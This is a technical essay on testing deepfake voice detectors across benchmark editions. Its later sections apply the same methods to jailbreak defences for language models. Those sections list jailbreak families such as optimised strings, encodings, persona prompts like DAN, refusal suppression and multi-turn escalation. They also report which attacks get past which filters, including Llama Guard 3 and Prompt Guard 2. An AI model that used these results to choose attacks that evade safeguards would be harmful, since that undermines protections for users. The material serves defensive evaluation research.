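The bounds are optimistic because they wrongly assume that the 16 attacks are independent, random draws from future attacks. The attacks are not independent, and the real number of separate trials is closer to nine. They are also not a random sample of future attacks, because volunteers built them with the technology of the time. Tuning against stand-in detectors may make them harder than a typical future attack, but fraudsters will also choose whatever works, and some will use methods that nobody has invented yet. No statistical correction can fix this, so the true share could be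 well above the bound.

### Resampling by family

When some attacks succeed and others fail, an organiser can estimate the uncertainty in an average by resampling whole families:

1. Draw families at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the recordings from each family drawn, and recalculate the average.
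3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.
4. To compare two detectors, use the same draws for both and record the difference each time.

Applying this to the nine underlying programs gives T45 an average cost 0.029 lower than T27's, with an interval from about zero to 0.065. T27 has the lower average cost in about 3% of the draws. T45 is therefore probably the better detector on attacks like these, but the evidence is much weaker than one would expect from half a million recordings.

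*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) similarly compares two calibration methods, one of which had an EER 1.72 percentage points lower than the other. Resampling recordings gave an interval of 0.67 to 2.65 points for this reduction, and resampling speakers gave almost the same interval. Resampling the eight groups of held-out attacks gave an interval from 3.66 points better to 0.12 points worse, so the improvement might not hold for other attacks.

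Resampling can't account for families missing from the test, and its intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a handful of families. If a defence stops every family completely, every draw gives the same perfect result and the interval has zero width. In that case, the upper bound in the table is the better figure to report.

### What to report

A benchmark should publish at least these figures for each defence:

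1. The false rejection and false acceptance rates at a threshold fixed before the test, with an explanation of how the developers or organisers set it. The false rejection rate should be separate for each source of genuine speech.
2. The actual and minimum costs, along with the prices and the share of attacks that they assume. Cllr is worth adding if buyers will set their own thresholds.
3. The false acceptance rate for every attack family at that same threshold, the average with each family weighted equally, and the name and result of the worst family. If recording conditions vary, the worst combination of family and condition belongs here too.
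4. The number of families, the rule for grouping them, and an interval from resampling by family. If no family succeeded, the upper bound should replace the interval.
5. The EER, for comparison with older results.

Most of this list also applies to jailbreak tests, where the two error rates are the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests refused. The organisers also need a reliable way to judge which attempts succeeded, and they should state how many attempts the attacker had.

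## Measuring the gap between editions

A benchmark with several editions can measure a defence's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its error on the conditions it was developed for and its error on new ones. If a detector has an equal error rate (EER) of 3% on the test set of the edition it was developed for and 16% on another edition's, its gap is 13 percentage points. The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because a new edition usually changes the attacks, speakers, microphones and audio compression at once.

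There are three ways to compare detectors across editions:

- **Old detectors on a new edition.** This shows whether defences already in use would cope with the change. A bad result could mean that the new test is unfamiliar or simply that it is harder.
- **New detectors on old editions.** This shows whether newer detectors can still do what older ones could. Failure is hard to excuse when the attacks have been public for years, but success may only mean that the developers trained on them.
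- **Old and new detectors on data from outside the challenge.** Neither group benefits from the organisers' habits, such as taking all genuine speech from one source. However, nobody controlled how these recordings were made, so some labels may be wrong and the cause of an error is hard to trace.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why the first comparison needs a reference point. They trained one detector design, built on a pre-trained speech model, on the training sets of different editions and evaluated each version on the ASVspoof 5 test. The EER was 10.86% for the version trained on 2019 data and 10.55% for the version trained on ASVspoof 5 data, so newer training data would have helped very little. The test was hard for this design with either training set. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for the effect of using a detector five years out of date. The version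 trained on 2015 data had an EER of 19.60%, which does show the effect of outdated training data.

### The 2021 deepfake task

In the 2021 deepfake task, 23 of the 33 detectors had equal error rates below 10% on the progress subset, but all had rates above 15% on the evaluation subset, which added real and fake speech from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges.

The new attacks are an obvious possible cause, since the test included fakes from more than 100 programs. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* calls unseen generation methods the hardest problem in the field. To find the cause, the organisers recalculated the EERs in *ASVspoof 2021* using genuine speech from one source and fakes from another. The table shows the results for the top two entries and the RawNet2 baseline, with all types of compression included.

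| Genuine speech | Fakes | T23 | T20 | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 16.04% | 22.38% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 0.33% | 2.41% | 6.21% |
| 2019 | 2018 and 2020 challenges | 0.60% | 1.98% | 3.09% |
| 2018 challenge | All sources | 23.39% | 27.64% | 34.44% |
| 2020 challenge | All sources | 16.98% | 19.77% | 31.48% |

Replacing the familiar fakes with the new ones raised T23's EER by only 0.27 percentage points when the genuine speech came from 2019. The other four leading entries and RawNet2 had lower EERs on the new fakes. But with genuine speech from the 2018 challenge, T23's EER was 23.39%. Most of the gap therefore came from unfamiliar genuine speech rather than the new attacks.

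The detectors gave similar scores to fakes from all three sources, but they scored genuine recordings from the two Voice Conversion Challenges consistently lower than genuine recordings from 2019. If a website had kept its old threshold, its main problem would have been real recordings wrongly flagged as fake.

Compression was not the main cause either, since T23's 0.33% on 2019 material includes compressed recordings. The same team's entry also had an EER of only 1.32% on the telephone task, where most of the recordings had passed through phone or internet-call networks.

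The new attacks did matter within the Voice Conversion Challenge material, where fakes made with neural vocoders had higher EERs than those made with older methods, whatever the compression. Differences between attacks have little effect when genuine speech scores far above all of them, but they determine which fakes get through once genuine scores drop into the same range.

Silence makes the breakdown less certain. The organisers' non-speech detector, which measures only the share of silence, could separate 2019 genuine speech from most of the new fakes. T23 did much better than that detector, so it must have used other evidence too. But if it relied on silence at all, the new attacks would have looked easier than they were, and the new genuine speech would have seemed to account for more of the gap than it did.

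The hidden subset without silence can't be used to answer this question, because all its deepfake recordings came from 2019 material. To answer it, the organisers would have to equalise the silences in all three sources and recalculate the table. There were also only 26 new speakers, too few to represent unfamiliar speech in general.

A broader experiment found the same sensitivity to genuine speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, paired nine collections of genuine speech with fakes from 164 synthesis programs. They calculated a separate EER for each pair. These are the results for one detector trained on 2019 data:

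| Genuine speech | Average EER over 164 programs | EER on the hardest program |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK studio recordings | 1% | 40% |
| Clean audiobooks | 5% | 85% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11% | 95% |
| Celebrity interviews, first collection | 20% | 98% |
| Celebrity interviews, second collection | 22% | 98% |

The fakes are the same in every row. The detector's training speech also came from VCTK, which probably explains the 1%. An organiser who tested this detector only against VCTK speech would have reported about one-twentieth of the average error found with the second interview collection. The attacks matter as well, since the last column includes an EER of 40% for the detector against one program, even with familiar genuine speech.

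### Simulated and real replay

Replay attacks provide another test of whether results carry over, because organisers can simulate them on a computer or record them in real rooms. The 2019 challenge ranked replay detectors on simulated attacks. The organisers also hid some attacks recorded in three real rooms in the test, but left them out of the ranking. The table compares the five leading entries with the two baselines.

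| Detector | EER on simulated replay | EER on real replay |
|---|---|---|
| T28 | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| T45 | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| T44 | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| T10 | 0.66% | 32.04% |
| T24 | 0.77% | 31.67% |
| First baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The first baseline's EER was 28 times T28's on simulated replay but less than half of T28's on real replay. Anyone choosing a detector by the official ranking, which was based on simulated replay, would have passed over the one that did best of the seven on real replay. T28's entry combined three detectors, one of which alone had an EER of 0.52% on simulated replay and 19.68% on real replay. The combination did slightly better than that detector on simulated replay but much worse on real replay.

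The real recordings contained background noise and the simulated ones did not. The two sets of results agreed better in quieter rooms. The leading detectors may have learnt quirks of the simulation, or they may just have been unable to cope with noise. Adding recorded room noise to the simulated test would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

In 2021 the organisers ranked replay detectors on real recordings, although teams still had only simulated ones to train on. This time the organisers hid a simulated subset in the test, built from echoes and background noise measured in the same rooms with the same microphones. One might expect detectors trained on simulated replay to do better on this subset than on the real recordings.

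The ten leading detectors generally did worse on the simulated replays than on real ones. Four had costs above 0.99, where a detector that contributes nothing scores 1. *ASVspoof 2021* suggests that the simulation lacked traces of real recording and playback that the detectors were using. Difficulty also hardly varied across the simulated rooms and devices, whereas real replays were harder to detect when the attacker had a better microphone or loudspeaker, or recorded the victim from closer up.

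Simulated tests therefore made detectors look far too good in 2019 and too bad in 2021, so no fixed correction can convert between simulated and real results. Simulation is still useful for training data and for changing one factor at a time, but a ranking should be based on real replays. Even the real recordings of 2021 were a compromise, because the "genuine" speech came from a high-quality loudspeaker. Detectors had to distinguish speech played once from speech that had been recorded and played again.

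The 2021 replay task also shows that a small gap can be misleading. Most detectors did about equally badly on the progress and evaluation subsets. Benchmark organisers should publish both error rates along with the difference.

### The ASVspoof 5 leaders on other data

After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues invited the top five teams in the open condition for spoofing detection to test their detectors on other data. All except the winner, T45, accepted. Each detector scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each test set. One of these sets, In-the-Wild, is the collection of celebrity and politician clips on which Zhou and Wang's threshold failed.

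| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | 2015 | 2019, synthesis and conversion | 2021, telephone | 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.40% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

(Team labels change from one edition to the next, so this T23 need not be the team that won the 2021 deepfake task.)

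All four detectors had EERs between 3.3% and 4.4% on their own edition. On the other sets their EERs were between 10% and 27%, except for T43's 6.85% on In-the-Wild. T43 had the lowest EER of the four on that set but by far the highest on the 2019 test and the 2021 telephone test, so a buyer would have ranked it first or last depending on which of these sets they used.

The newer detectors did poorly on the older attacks. The winning entry in 2019 had an EER of 0.22% on that year's test, while the four ASVspoof 5 detectors had EERs of at least 16% on a sample of it. The comparison favours the 2019 winner, which had trained on the same kind of studio speech as the test used, with the same telltale silences. Still, the newer detectors clearly lacked some of the older ones' abilities.

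The results do not show whether the genuine speech or the attacks caused the errors, because each detector has only one EER per test set. The organisers could find out without running the detectors again, by pairing each of the six sets of genuine scores with each of the six sets of fake scores. The resulting 36 EERs for each detector would extend the 2021 breakdown to every edition.

### Whether more training data closes the gap

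Wang and colleagues tested whether more training data helps detectors that fail on unfamiliar data. They trained detectors on the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, alone and in every combination, and tested each version on 14 sets. The table gives part of the results.

| Test set | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.35% | 8.13% | 8.83% | 3.89% |
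| 2021, telephone | 8.86% | 10.21% | 10.55% | 7.28% |
| 2021, deepfake | 4.58% | 5.20% | 3.42% | 1.80% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.86% | 10.55% | 12.18% | 11.67% |
| In-the-Wild | 10.68% | 2.50% | 2.01% | 3.06% |
| Codecfake, made with neural audio codecs | 34.10% | 21.68% | 25.88% | 25.09% |
| DFADD | 15.92% | 1.46% | 2.79% | 5.44% |
| Sonar | 33.03% | 25.59% | 15.48% | 25.64% |
| Average of all 14 sets | 17.04% | 11.74% | 11.03% | 11.74% |

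Adding both older training sets to ASVspoof 5 left the average unchanged at 11.74%. Results improved on six test sets and got worse on eight. The improvements included the 2019 test and both 2021 tests, which share their main source of genuine speech with the older training data. The detector got worse on Codecfake, DFADD and even the ASVspoof 5 test. On Sonar, adding the 2015 data to ASVspoof 5 lowered the EER by about ten points, and then adding the 2019 data raised it by about the same amount.

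*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Adding ASVspoof 5 data to a training set of 2019 and proprietary recordings improved the detector's performance on the 2021 hidden subsets but worsened it on In-the-Wild and, unexpectedly, on ASVspoof 5 itself. The best overall results came from leaving the ASVspoof 5 recordings out of the training set and having the detector learn from a second detector trained only on those recordings.

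The challenge leaders may have tuned their detectors to ASVspoof 5 at the expense of other data. Trained on ASVspoof 5 alone, Wang and colleagues' single detector had an EER of 10.55% on that edition's test, about three times as high as the leaders'. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 2.50%, far below those of all four leaders. The comparison is rough because the test samples differed in size.

Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. They trained one detector design on random samples of two large datasets, from 1% to the whole set. Results on other datasets were mostly best with 10% or 20% of the recordings and got worse with more, probably because the detector was overfitting to the generation methods in its training data.

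They then built a small training set from four datasets, with 10,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 fakes from each of 53 generation methods. The table shows average EERs over three collections, including In-the-Wild, that contributed no training data.

| Training set | Recordings | Generation methods | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mixed set | 63,000 | 53 | 13.03% |
| SpeechFake, Chinese and English | 704,862 | 30 | 17.52% |
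| SpoofCeleb | 2,540,421 | 10 | 19.67% |
| CD-ADD | 106,563 | 5 | 21.65% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 182,357 | 8 | 27.92% |

The small set did best, with about one-fortieth as many recordings as SpoofCeleb. Some of its advantage may come from being small, since the first experiment found that samples of a dataset often beat the whole. A fairer comparison would use 63,000 recordings for every training set. The number of methods can't fully explain the results, because CD-ADD has fewer methods than ASVspoof 5 but produced a better detector.

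### Deepfakes collected from circulation

Challenge organisers make or commission their own fakes, while other researchers have tested detectors on fakes already published online. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, the In-the-Wild dataset. It contains 17.2 hours of fake speech from 219 video and audio files openly advertised as deepfakes, and 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the same 58 people, in clips chosen for their similar background noise, emotion and length.

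Müller and colleagues trained twelve detector designs on 2019 data. RawGAT-ST did best on the 2019 test, with an EER of 1.2%, but its EER on In-the-Wild was 37.2%. The lowest EER on In-the-Wild was 33.9%, from a version of RawNet2, and many designs did worse than guessing. They then retrained RawNet2 with the 2019 test set added to its training data. This added 11 attack programs but no new source of genuine speech, and the EER was still 33.1%. That fits the 2021 finding that unfamiliar genuine speech was the larger problem.

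Detectors have since become much better on this collection. One trained on Yi and colleagues' small mixed set reached an EER of 2.06%. Pre-trained speech models probably account for much of the improvement, but In-the-Wild has also been public since 2022, so researchers could choose designs that do well on it. Its fakes are also unusual. Many have celebrities saying absurd things, which made them easy to label, whereas a fraudster would try to sound plausible.

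Error rates are high again on newer collections. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven social media platforms. They tested 11 existing detectors. Nine of these had EERs below 8% on the 2019 test but between 40% and 50%, close to guessing, on the new collection.

Li and colleagues also trained one detector design on eight different datasets. Five of the results show how little In-the-Wild now reveals about newer material:

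| Training set | EER on In-the-Wild | EER on ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechFake, Chinese and English | 2.62% | 32.92% |
| SpoofCeleb | 3.59% | 27.65% |
| 2019 | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 14.39% | 42.89% |
| Fake Speech Wild | 47.98% | 36.79% |

Wang and colleagues used the same training data as the ASVspoof 5 row and, like Li and colleagues, started from a pre-trained speech model. They reported 2.50% on In-the-Wild, whereas Li and colleagues found 14.39%. Differences in design and training evidently have a large effect, so one detector's gap is weak evidence about its training dataset.

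ML-ITW's own EERs may be somewhat too high. About 92% of its YouTube clips are genuine, while 86% of those from Douyin, a Chinese video platform, are fake. If a platform's compression lowers the scores of everything posted there, pooling the platforms will produce errors even for a detector that separates real from fake well on each platform. Results by platform would show whether this happens, but Li and colleagues report results only by language. They also labelled some clips as fake because the words were out of character for the speaker, so a few could be human impersonations.

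The fakes in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* are closer to those that cause harm. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that social media users and users of TrueMedia.org, a deepfake-checking service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Their audio data covers 56.5 hours and 42 languages. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

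| Detector | AUC on 2019 test | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training on 60% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3, with a pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 89% of the time. These figures may be too favourable, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio. When they could not trace a clip's source, they marked the clip as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. Fakes that commercial detectors miss were therefore more likely to be left out. But people tended to submit clips they could not judge for themselves, so the clips in the collection are probably harder to classify than the average deepfake online.

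Further training removed most of the gap, but the results in the last column come from the other 40% of the same collection. They show that training on matching examples helps, but they are weak evidence of performance on the next collection. Even after the extra training, background music still lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and raised the share of missed fakes by 26. Music is easy to add and already common in deepfakes.

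Such improvements can be local. For *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of speech from four media platforms. Detectors trained on part of this collection and altered copies of public datasets reached an average EER of 3.54% across their test sets. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, a detector trained on Fake Speech Wild alone had an EER of 47.98% on In-the-Wild. A company can do well on its own platform by collecting data there, but the result may not hold elsewhere.

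### Finding the cause with a two-by-two table

An organiser can find the source of a gap by testing each combination of old or new genuine inputs with old or new attacks. The 2021 breakdown came close but did not pair the new genuine speech with the 2019 fakes alone. It also calculated the EER for each combination at a different threshold. A fixed threshold makes the results easier to interpret, because the share of genuine recordings rejected then depends only on the genuine speech, and the share of fakes accepted depends only on the fakes.

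1. **Collect four sets of recordings.** They are genuine speech from the old source, genuine speech from the new source, old attacks and new attacks. None should have been used to train the detector.

2. **Remove accidental differences.** Equalise volume, length and silence across all four sets, and apply the same types of compression to each. Keep unaltered copies as well, to see how much this changes the results.

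3. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it on separate recordings from the old edition and do not change it. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) used this method to study speech in which the speaker's emotion changes partway through. Its authors set each detector's threshold on speech with a steady emotion, then measured how both types of error changed.

4. **Calculate the cost of each combination.** With the ASVspoof 5 weights, this is 1.9 times the false rejection rate plus the false acceptance rate.

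Suppose a detector rejects 4% of the old genuine recordings and 30% of the new ones, and accepts 3% of the old fakes and 8% of the new ones. The costs are:

| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old genuine speech | 0.106 | 0.156 |
| New genuine speech | 0.600 | 0.650 |

The gap is 0.650 − 0.106 = 0.544. New genuine speech accounts for 1.9 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 0.494 of it, or 91%, and new attacks account for 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.050. The two parts always add up to the whole gap when the threshold is fixed, but they may not with EERs, because the threshold changes from one combination to the next.

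5. **Check whether a new threshold would help.** Calculate the EER for each combination too. If the detector above had an EER of 4% on new genuine speech and new attacks, its scores would merely have shifted, and choosing a new threshold would solve most of the problem. If the EER was 20%, genuine and fake scores would overlap too much for any threshold to work well, and the detector itself would need improvement. Zhou and Wang's detector had both problems on In-the-Wild.

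6. **Separate the attack program from the speech it imitates.** New attacks usually copy new speakers, as they did in 2021, so a detector may be reacting to the speakers' recordings and not to the program. To check, run the old attack programs on the new speakers and add the results as a third set of fakes. If the detector accepts 3% of the old fakes, 7% of this third set and 8% of the new fakes, the new speech accounts for most of the increase.

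7. **Repeat with several sources and attack families.** One new source of genuine speech may be peculiar, just as one attack may be. Kwok and colleagues' nine collections and 164 programs are a larger version of the same table. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) regroups their results by type of genuine speech and by the year each program came out. This helps to show whether errors are rising with newer programs or whether one kind of speech is difficult in every year.

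## Testing jailbreak defences on attack families they have not seen

Much of what the ASVspoof organisers learnt applies directly to jailbreak tests. An organiser can withhold whole attack families, remove shortcut cues, fix thresholds in advance and report results for each family separately. But jailbreaks differ from fake voices in ways that affect how to design a test and interpret its scores.

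### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

The organisers of a speech test already know which recordings are fake, but those running a jailbreak test have to decide whether each answer is harmful and useful. Most use another language model as the judge, so any answer it misjudges is miscounted in the attack success rate.

An attacker can often send a chatbot the same request dozens of times with little effort and get different answers, so a success rate means little without the number of tries. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, an old open model, without using any jailbreak. About a third of single attempts succeeded. With 5 tries per request, 58 of the requests succeeded at least once, rising to 83 with 15 tries and 98 with 80.

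Jailbreak defences can act at several points, whereas a spoofing detector examines only the recording. Luo and Han distinguish six: the model's training, a filter on incoming prompts, a change to the prompt (such as an added safety reminder), intervention while the model generates its answer, revision of the finished answer, and a filter on the answer. An unfamiliar attack that gets past the input filter may still fail at the output filter, which only has to recognise a harmful answer. Organisers therefore need results for the whole system as well as for each layer.

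Finally, jailbreak families are harder to separate. Because a jailbreak is text, an attacker can easily combine techniques. For example, a role-play prompt translated into a rare language belongs to two families.

### Grouping jailbreaks by mechanism

A grouping for held-out tests should follow what the attacker does to the request, since that is what a defence has to cope with. Six families cover most published attacks:

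| Family | What the attacker does | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Adds characters that an automated search has found to work | GCG, DSN |
| Encoding | Writes the request in a cipher or a rare language | Base64, Zulu translation |
| Task disguise | Hides the request inside another job, such as completing code | CodeAttack, SequentialBreak, ReNeLLM |
| Persona and rule changes | Gives the model a character to play or new rules about refusing | DAN, Refusal Suppression |
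| Persuasion | Supplies a plausible reason or gentler wording | PAP, PAIR |
| Accumulated context | Works up to the request over many messages or examples | Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking |

Published taxonomies only partly match this grouping. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five types: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. The optimisation-based and multi-turn types have close counterparts in the table, but "manual" and "generation-based" describe how somebody produced the prompt. Luo and Han also group attacks partly by how attackers make them. They put ReNeLLM and PAP together because both use a language model to write the prompts, although ReNeLLM hides the request in a task and PAP argues for it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) divides attacks into obfuscation, code and templates, which is closer to a grouping by mechanism but has no obvious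 place for long conversations.

Luo and Han's results show why a prompt's origin is a poor basis for grouping attacks into families. They class two attacks, Adaptive and DSN, as products of a search that uses a model's internals. On Vicuna, a filter that measures perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) cut DSN's success rate from 93% to 1% but left Adaptive's at 100%. Another filter, Prompt Guard 2, stopped Adaptive completely but let DSN succeed on 60% of requests. Adaptive combines an optimised string with a readable template, which probably keeps the prompt's average perplexity low, and it should be labelled as both an optimised-string attack and a template attack.

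The same results cast some doubt on the grouping in the table above. SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM are both task disguises, but with the output filter Llama Guard 3 in place, SequentialBreak succeeded 97% of the time on Vicuna and ReNeLLM 39%. As with speech, though, the grouping should be judged by whether training a defence on one attack helps to stop the other.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran an experiment of this kind with a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin first withheld one collection of prompts at a time from training, then every collection in the same category.

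| Category | Accuracy with one collection withheld | Accuracy with the whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The classifier did much worse on each of the two collections of plain harmful requests when the other was missing from its training data, so these requests behave like a family. Training on one of the two jailbreak collections hardly improved results on the other. However, the training data apparently still included some mixed collections that contain jailbreaks, so the classifier may have seen attacks related to the withheld ones. Labelling each prompt by mechanism, rather than whole collections, would avoid this problem.

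### A leave-one-family-out test

A leave-one-family-out test withholds each family in turn, as organisers can do with speech attacks. For jailbreaks, it works as follows:

1. Choose two separate lists of harmful requests, one for training and one for testing. Put every request on each list through the attacks of every family, so that a difference between families cannot come from their subject matter.

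2. Label each attack with all its mechanisms. To withhold encodings, remove every attack that uses one, including combinations such as an encoded role-play. Remove them from the data for tuning and choosing thresholds too.

3. Train the defence on the remaining families. Set its threshold so that it refuses the same share of ordinary users' prompts in every round.

4. Attack it with the withheld family, using the same number of tries per request each time.

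5. Train one more version on all the families. This shows whether the defence can learn to stop a family at all.

The figures in the next table are invented. They are attack success rates for an imaginary defence.

| Family | No defence | Family included in training | Family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Encoding | 70% | 3% | 66% |
| Task disguise | 85% | 5% | 6% |
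| Persona and rule changes | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Persuasion | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| Accumulated context | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Average | 60% | 3.5% | 14% |

An organiser who split the prompts at random would have reported an average attack success rate of about 3.5%, because every family would have been in the training data. The defence does almost nothing against encodings it has not seen, even though the average with families withheld is 14%, about three-quarters lower than without the defence. An attacker who tried each family once would find this weakness within about six attempts.

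The 3% in the middle column shows that the developers could fix this weakness by adding encoded prompts to the training data. They could not do the same for an attack family nobody has thought of yet, and the 66% suggests how badly the defence might do against one.

Organisers can run this test only on the layers they train themselves, because the developers of a commercial model may already have trained it on every published family and rarely say whether they have. One alternative is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the accuracy of safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The most consistent filter's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts, while another's fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The new prompts used professional-sounding justifications, so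 they may have been harder as well as unfamiliar.

### What happens to defences on unfamiliar attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested how well a defence could adapt after its developers had seen a few examples of an attack. This is easier than defending against a new family. The researchers used six attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy's examples, which they used to train or adjust five defences. After one example of each strategy, the best defence, a retrained input filter, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of "out-of-distribution" attacks by 93.6%.

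Those out-of-distribution attacks were variants of the six known strategies. For example, the defenders saw requests in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes, and the test used Morse code. The study shows that a defence can learn a family from very few examples, but the test did not include any entirely new family. Even on variants, the weaker methods lost much of their advantage. For example, a defence based on text-matching rules nearly matched the retrained filter on familiar attacks but did clearly worse on the variants.

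*AdaptiveGuard* tested the filter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten with each of three attacks assumed to be absent from the filter's training data. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten ones. Because the requests were the same each time, the drop must come from the rewriting.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) comes closest to the invented test. It withheld one type of jailbreak from training at a time. Detection fell most for "ethical appeal", the type least like the others. Three of the other types belonged to one group, "privilege escalation", so withholding one of them left two related types in the training data. The amount of training data also varied between rounds, which makes the types harder to compare.

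In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, Fomin's classifier had an AUC of 0.996. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset from training in turn. Across four language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with attacks, because 11 of the 17 datasets in this comparison contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier could therefore label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. The silences in the 2019 speech data were a similar shortcut.

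*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. The paper tests four detectors, all of which read a model's internals, against 12 jailbreak families. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The harmful references come from general collections of harmful requests, not from the 12 families. The table gives the share of attacks that MTK caught on two language models, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

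| Family | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, an optimised string in a template | 0.2% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 75.2% | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN, templates evolved by a program | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| DrAttack, a request split into parts | 86.2% | 12.4% |
| PAIR, rewriting by another language model | 82.8% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 12 families | 74.2% | 60.8% |

The same detector missed nearly all SAA attacks on one model and caught all of them on the other, so a detector's result on one model is poor evidence of how it will perform on another. The 100% result also depended on the choice of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew different ones, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

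MTK's AUC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.918, but a detector with an AUC that high can still miss every attack at a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed. This would happen if every attack prompt scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the rest. On a larger set of 850 different requests in the SAA format, MTK caught 96.9% without the optimised string and 0.7% with it, so it could recognise the underlying requests when the string was absent.

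Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-style ones. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. (All figures are averages over three sets of references.) Developers should therefore retest a defence on all the other families after adding one to its training data.

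Not every such test finds a large drop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld, in turn, each of four families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and its detector caught an average of 99.98% with no false alarms. All four families have the same aim, so the detector may have learned a trait they share, and they may count as one family under the definition used for speech.

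### The CASCADE comparison

Luo and Han's study is the broadest controlled comparison here, with 19 attacks and 15 defences. They allowed every attack in a group the same number of tries, from 5 to 80 depending on the group, and used the same 100 harmful requests and judge throughout. They ran all the attacks on six undefended models and chose five strong ones to represent the rest. They then tested defences against those five, alone and in combination.

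These are success rates on Vicuna. The "input pair" is Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard. The "full combination" has two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Input pair | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DSN | 93% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Refusal Suppression | 94% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| SequentialBreak | 100% | 97% | 9% | 5% |
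| ReNeLLM | 91% | 39% | 43% | 5% |

Across Vicuna and GPT-3.5, Llama Guard 3 reduced attack success rates by an average of 67%, but it barely affected SequentialBreak. The pair of input defences did much better on SequentialBreak but was weak against ReNeLLM. Combining layers helped because they had different weaknesses. The full combination reduced success rates by an average of 97.4% and added about two seconds per answer.

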